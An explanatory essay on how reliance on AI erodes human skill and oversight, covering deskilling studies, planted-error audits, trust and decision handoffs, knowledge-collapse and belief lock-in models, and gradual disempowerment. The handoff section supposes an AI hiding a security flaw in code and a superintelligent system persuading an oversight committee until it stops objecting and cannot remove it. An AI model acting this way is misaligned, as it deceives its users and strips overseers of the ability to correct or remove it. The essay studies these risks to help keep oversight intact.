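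A run of correct answers could lead a user to stop checking a system too soon. If the system makes a serious mistake in one of every 500 answers, she has about a two-thirds chance of seeing none in her first 200. If she checks all 200 and finds none, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5%. Checking every answer would still be worthwhile if the harm from one serious mistake outweighed the effort of 500 checks. But by then checking may feel like a waste of time. If she stops, she will count any mistake she fails to notice as another success, so her confidence can keep rising although she is no longer learning anything about the system.

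### What Go and chess players learned

Professional Go players are the best-known case of people improving after machines overtook them. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Shin and co-authors later used a strong Go program to judge the quality of millions of moves from professional games going back to 1950. Players' decisions improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, which suggests that they did more than copy the machine.

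Schut and co-authors extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that human players did not appear to use, and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. This is evidence that experts can learn something from an AI system that no person could have taught them, though the sample was small and solving puzzles isn't the same as winning games.

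Go and chess have conditions that protect skill. The rules forbid players to use a computer during a match, so they gain nothing from AI unless they can remember or understand what it has shown them. They find out within hours whether their judgement was good, and thousands of rivals are ready to exploit any weakness. An official who commissions an epidemic plan can consult the AI system while she decides, and she may never learn whether a different plan would have worked better. The games show that people can work with far stronger systems and become better at their own work, but they give much less reason to expect this in jobs where nobody has to perform without help.

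### What helps

The remedies with the best evidence change what the AI system does. Hints did less harm than answers in the Turkish trial. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. But making people do everything themselves is not always better. Students in a semester-long trial were much less likely to revise their work when the AI only asked them to reflect than when it told them what to change.

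These methods suit tasks that people can do with some guidance, and help less with problems that people cannot solve at all. Hints are of little use to a mathematician who could not find a proof however many she was given, but she could still ask the AI system to question her about a finished proof until she understood it.

People can also write down their own answer before they see the AI system's. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and co-authors tested this and other ways of making people think before they took the advice. Participants accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation, but they disliked the methods that worked best. Answering first also keeps a person's opinion independent, so agreement with the system still counts as evidence. But it takes up much of the time the system would have saved. Interventions in general have had mixed results. In Raees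 and Papangelis' review, an intervention improved people's reliance on AI in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Regular practice without AI, the obvious answer to Bainbridge's problem, probably helps people who are still learning, but its value for experienced professionals is less clear. The Polish doctors did plenty of work without AI, and their detection rate still seems to have fallen. If this happened because they became less attentive, more days without AI might not have helped unless someone also measured their results and told them. Tests without AI, like programming contests, at least show who still has the skill. None of the studies above randomly assigned professionals to a schedule of practice without AI, so they don't show how much practice is enough.

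An employer can plant known errors in an AI system's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This counters calibration debt by making failures common enough to keep reviewers alert, and it lets the employer estimate how many real errors they miss. If reviewers catch 44% of the planted errors, as the experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos did, and also find 22 real ones, the work probably contained about 50 real errors, of which 28 remain. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and nobody can plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Experiments are still needed to show whether such drills keep people skilled over the years as well as alert.

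Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI should have to write down their reasons in their own words. This could reveal when someone does not understand a plan, unless they have the AI write the reasons too.

### Which losses matter

Losing some skills does little harm. Few people need to find square roots by hand, because calculators are reliable and almost always available. Ibrahim and colleagues call this kind of loss narrow deskilling and contrast it with a broad loss of skills such as critical reasoning, writing and judgement. Language models make more mistakes than calculators, and people use these broader skills to evaluate all kinds of information, including the models' output.

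If people can keep using an AI system, losing the ability to do its work themselves matters mainly when the system fails or goes offline. A hospital could prepare for this without keeping every doctor fully skilled at working without AI. It could make sure that some doctors on each shift are, or postpone non-urgent colonoscopies until the system is running again. The Norwegian results also suggest that inexperienced doctors find more polyps with AI, and so would miss some if they refused it to protect their skills.

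Losing the ability to check the system matters even if it never goes offline. Suppose it gets 5% of its answers wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, leaving 2.5% of all answers wrong and undetected. If her skill fades until she catches only a fifth of the errors, that figure rises to 4%. A better system could make up for this. If it got only 3% of its answers wrong, the figure would be 2.4% even with the weaker reviewer.

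But people would have to know that the system had improved, and they may be relying on the reviewer to tell them. Suppose the system still makes errors in 5% of its answers, but the reviewer, who used to catch half of them, now catches only a fifth. She used to find errors in 2.5% of the answers and now finds them in 1%. If she believes that she still catches half, she will conclude that the error rate has fallen to 2% and that she can safely check less. Planting known errors among the answers would expose her mistake, because she would miss most of those too.

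It is less clear whether people can keep the skill of checking without doing the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin think their participants without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them, which suggests people need to do at least some of the work. Yet the AI users with the best quiz scores had let the assistant write the code and then questioned it. The official may not have to draft every epidemic plan herself. She could occasionally draft one before looking at the AI system's version, and have a colleague hide a false assumption in some of the system's other plans.

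## Whether dependence can be kept partial and reversible

A health official who can no longer judge epidemic plans could ask a colleague who still can, unless everyone in her agency has lost the skill too. Suppose 20 people at the agency can write a plan without AI, and three of them leave each year. The agency does not replace them because an AI system drafts the plans. After five years only five remain, and training a new one takes four years. The agency came to depend on the system without anyone choosing that, because each decision not to hire saved money and did no visible harm.

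### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft that the AI Futures Project posted for comment, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a *trust handoff*, people give AI systems the power to do them serious harm and count on the systems not to use it. (Philosophers often use "trust" more strictly, for relying on someone who can take responsibility.) In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still signs them. The draft compares this to a child king whose word is law but whose grand vizier makes the decisions, so that anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier rather than the king.

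Small handoffs of trust and decisions to AI systems are already common. A programmer has handed over trust if she would not notice an AI system hiding a security flaw in her code, and she has handed over decisions if she accepts almost every change it suggests. At the largest scale, handing over trust would mean that AI systems could take over the world if they tried, and handing over decisions would mean that they steer society in practice.

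A system can deserve trust without being a good choice to make the decisions. The draft gives the example of a nonprofit's chief executive who would never lie to the board and would leave if dismissed, but who has different values and takes the organisation in a direction the board never wanted. The AI Futures Project tentatively expects the people in charge of AI to trust it too early and hand decisions over to it too late.

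Both kinds of handoff can become hard to reverse through a series of small steps. In one of the group's scenarios, a human committee has the authority to overrule a superintelligent system. Whenever the committee objects, the system explains why the objection is wrong, and the members come to agree. Eventually they stop objecting because it only wastes time. They still have their authority but no longer know when to use it. Trust can build up similarly if a company lets a system write code, then help secure the company's network, then design its own successor. Each step may look reasonable after the last one went well, but together they could leave the company unable to remove the system.

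Some agreements might depend on people being unable to withdraw their trust in AI. The draft suggests that the United States and China could have AI systems enforce a treaty, because neither government can rely on the other to keep its word. This would reassure them only if neither could switch the systems off when the treaty became inconvenient.

One reader of the draft called the distinction "slippery". A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but people don't usually describe its shareholders as having handed over trust. The reader also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight people have, how good the checks are, and whether power is held by one AI system or several competing ones. Institutions can use these questions more easily because they can answer them year by year without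 identifying when trust was handed over.

Another reader asked whether part of decision handoff could be called "epistemic handoff". The reader thought that if a president makes all his own decisions but bases them on AI-written briefings, this starts to look like a disguised decision handoff. The president would keep the formal power to decide but lose the ability to tell whether the briefings are right.

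### When people stop adding to what others know

A programmer who fixes a rare bug gets most of the benefit from having her own program work again. If she also explains the fix on a public site such as Stack Overflow, other programmers benefit, but she gains little. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, built a mathematical model of what might happen if AI removes her reason for working out the fix at all. It has four main assumptions:

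1. A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worth nothing without general knowledge.
2. People's efforts to learn produce both kinds, but people make the effort only for the sake of their own case.
3. AI systems give advice about particular cases and add nothing to general knowledge.
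4. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, which is higher when people are less uncertain. In each generation, people's learning adds an amount *A*, and changes in the world then add some uncertainty *s*:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *A*) + *s*

If *s* is 0.1 and both *X* and *A* are 5, then *X* stays at 5. If AI advice halves people's effort, *A* drops to 2.5 and *X* falls to about 4.3 in the next generation. *X* would level off at about 3.9 if effort stayed at that level. But learning about one's own case is less worthwhile when there is less general knowledge, so as *X* falls, people make less effort, and *X* falls further.

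Whether this decline can continue to zero depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards of learning. The critical value for the elasticity of effort is 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. When little general knowledge remains, the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, while the effort needed to maintain *X* is proportional to its square. So if *X* falls to a quarter of its level, the reward halves, and maintaining what is left takes a sixteenth of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still make a quarter of their earlier effort, which is more than enough for *X* to recover. With an elasticity of 6, they make only one sixty-fourth, and *X* keeps falling.

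Above an elasticity of 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, which Acemoglu and colleagues call *knowledge collapse*. More accurate AI advice raises the starting knowledge a society needs to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy every society collapses, whatever its starting knowledge. Below an elasticity of 4, people keep some general knowledge, but less of it as the advice improves. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, more accurate advice eventually makes people worse off in the long run. Sharing knowledge more widely always helps, but not by much. In the limit of very large groups, squaring the number of people who share what they learn only doubles the accuracy that society can tolerate.

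The argument for knowledge collapse is based on a model, and Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical. They also cite field studies which found that activity on Stack Overflow fell as people turned to AI tools, and that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects ChatGPT handles well. These studies support the first step of the argument, that people contribute less in public, but they do not show that society knows less, and some questions may no longer need a public answer.

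*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model on several grounds, including that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. This is a serious gap because the model's most alarming result depends on whether that elasticity is above or below 4. The paper also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, an assumption that is hard to defend after AI's work in mathematics in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge. General knowledge then can't fall to zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it.

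In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model learns for the same selfish reason. Real societies have older experts whose main work is preserving knowledge and passing it on, much as grandmothers help to raise children who are not their own. AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing this work. Robbins is right that a steady contribution from such people would rule out total collapse in the model, for the same reason that a contribution from AI does. But the contribution stays steady only if someone trains and pays new experts as the old ones retire.

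### Beliefs that go round in a loop

Developers train language models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer, and the models then influence what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could leave a whole population confident of something false.

In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of infections that happen in schools. They make their own measurements and tell an AI system what they believe. The system combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count some evidence twice. The system then learns from their updated beliefs, and they count the same evidence again.

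The harm from this feedback loop depends on how much weight the AI system gives each person's belief and how much weight each person gives the system's report. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each time beliefs pass from people to the system and back, the old evidence is multiplied by the number of people times the two weights. If that product is above 1, old evidence builds up faster than new measurements arrive, and the group settles permanently on a wrong value. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues simulated the equations, the group found the truth with a product of 0.9 and settled on a wrong value every time with a product of 1.1.

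The theorem does not show how wrong the group will be. The early errors of 100 people could largely cancel out, leaving them certain that the share is 31% when it is 30%. That would do little harm unless the true share later changed, because by then they would be too confident to learn from new measurements. Real weights also may not be high enough. If a system with a million users gave each a weight of one millionth, the product would stay below 1 as long as people trusted the system less than themselves.

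Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a disputed question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and summarised them. On all four questions they tried, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But Qiu and colleagues had told the copies how much to trust the authority. The copies also received no new evidence, whereas real people might argue with each other or look something up.

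Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas were in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion, across about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. They could examine three dates when a new version replaced an old one, and the trend turned downward at each. When they followed the most active individuals, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they are not sure why variety declined. People use a chatbot for different things as it improves, which could change what they write about without changing what they believe.

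How much harm such loops do may depend on how AI systems are designed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models systems that learn from people's beliefs and report back to them. Some ways of weighting the training data reliably help people learn across a broad range of conditions, but only if the system updates slowly enough. Separate systems for particular places or topics improved learning in every setting of the model, and replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic. This too is theory, but it gives institutions a reason not to send every question to the same system.

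### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments depend on citizens to work and pay taxes, and companies depend on their staff. Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that this dependence is part of the reason institutions serve people's interests, and that AI could remove it without any sudden takeover. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become better than people at more and more jobs, and organisations that use them outcompete those that don't.
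2. Governments come to need their citizens' work less, and so have less reason to give citizens a say.
3. AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, which can make it harder for people to organise.
4. People therefore have less power to reverse the earlier steps.

This could happen even if every AI system did what its developer intended, because companies and governments could still use them in ways that gradually leave most people out. Kulveit and co-authors think the loss could become permanent and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

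This argument rests on a reasoned scenario, without simulations or field data on AI. The nearest evidence comes from states that live off resources such as oil and depend little on taxes, some of which give their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so the institutions a country has when the change begins may matter a great deal.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats technology as the main force and people as bystanders. The scenario's many feedback loops all make the problem worse. In real societies, people who see their position declining form movements, demand laws or refuse to use a technology. Countries also adopt new technology at different speeds, so trends can split or reverse. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

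He is right that the scenario leaves out most of the resistance it would provoke, but he does not show that the resistance would succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If people wait to resist until institutions can manage without them, they may be just as angry but have much less power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI systems with good aims could turn out very well, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Its author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or from a few people seizing extreme power. Even someone who accepts this guess has a reason to want reversible handoffs, because people could be wrong about a system's aims.

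### What would keep dependence partial

Institutions could do several things to keep the option of relying less on AI. Each would require some sacrifice, and competition could gradually weaken all of them.

The official's agency could approve AI for one task at a time, for example letting a system forecast hospital admissions but not recommend school closures. It would then have to test the system on each task separately. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 checked cases without a failure, so ten tasks would take about 3,000 cases. Approvals also tend to spread, because each new task looks only slightly different from the last. The agency could make every approval expire after a year unless someone argues for renewing it. But if neighbouring agencies drop this rule and save money, its managers may start renewing approvals without reviewing them.

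People can also keep choosing the questions and the standards for a good answer. It helps to set the standards in advance, which the committee reviewing OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof failed to do. Before asking for a plan, the official could write down how many weeks of closed schools she would accept to prevent a given number of deaths. This takes time, and she might rule out a better plan she had not imagined. She also needs some information from outside the AI system, or the system will shape her standards as well as her plan. Companies face more pressure to give up this choice, because one that lets AI choose its research questions may get results sooner than rivals whose staff choose their own.

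**Independent checkers** can test a system without depending on its developer for their pay or their conclusions. They need access to information the developer would rather keep secret, and the skill to use it. If they rely on AI, it should be a different system from the one they are testing, since similar models make similar mistakes. The reader who called the idea of handoff slippery warned that competition tempts people to skimp on checks, as when a board doesn't want to interfere with a brilliant chief executive. A developer can also choose the most lenient checker, unless a regulator makes the choice.

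Publishing the reasons behind a system's choices would let many more people check those choices, but only if the reasons can be tested. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that people can approve a decision without understanding it. He cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. He proposes that every important choice come with the condition that would have changed it, stated so that an outsider can test it. For example, a system planning for an epidemic might recommend closing schools because they account for 40% of infections, and state that it would keep them open if the figure were below 20%. An outsider could then give the system a figure of 15% and see whether its advice changed.

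This would show whether the stated reason predicts what the system does, which is useful to anyone who has to decide when to stop following its advice. It would not show whether 40% was the right figure or what happened inside the system. Lumbroso supports the proposal with examples from his own work with AI, which he calls illustrations, not controlled evidence. Writing and testing such reasons takes time, and a company may not want its competitors to read them. A rule that covered all companies would remove the advantage of withholding them, but not the risk of giving useful information to competitors abroad.

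Finally, an institution can keep a group of people who can do the work without AI. Robbins proposes permanent jobs for senior practitioners in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, who would audit AI output and use the failures they find to improve standards. Such a group could also take over if the system failed. It would need some younger members who learn by doing the work, or the skill would disappear when the senior ones retire.

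Suppose the official's agency keeps ten planners at a cost of $1.5 million a year. If there is a 2% chance each year that it will suddenly have to stop using its AI system, the planners are worth their cost as a backup if they would prevent more than $75 million of harm when that happens. A bad epidemic could easily do more harm than that. But an agency without planners has about an 82% chance of going ten years without needing them, in which case it would save $15 million and look better run.

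The same problem affects the other measures, because their costs come every year and the benefits may not appear for a long time. People who argue that deference is unavoidable expect competition to eventually remove all such measures. Their argument is most convincing for armies and for AI companies racing each other. It is less convincing for courts, health agencies and licensed professions, which face less competition or work under rules that bind everyone in the field. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar similarly point out that years of compulsory training keep doctors learning even when AI gives them less reason to.

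Under one proposed remedy for knowledge collapse, a regulator would first suspend AI advice about particular cases until people had rebuilt enough general knowledge, then permanently limit the advice's accuracy by adding random errors. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. It is hard to imagine a government telling patients that it has made their diagnoses less accurate to keep other people learning, or stopping them from using a more accurate system abroad.

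An institution can test whether it could still stop relying on an AI system by working without it for a while. The official's agency could switch its system off for two weeks each year and have the staff write a plan for an invented disease. They might find that nobody remembers how to get the data, or that the only person who understands the old method is about to retire. The disease would have to be one for which the system had not already written a plan, because reusing that plan would make the exercise too easy.
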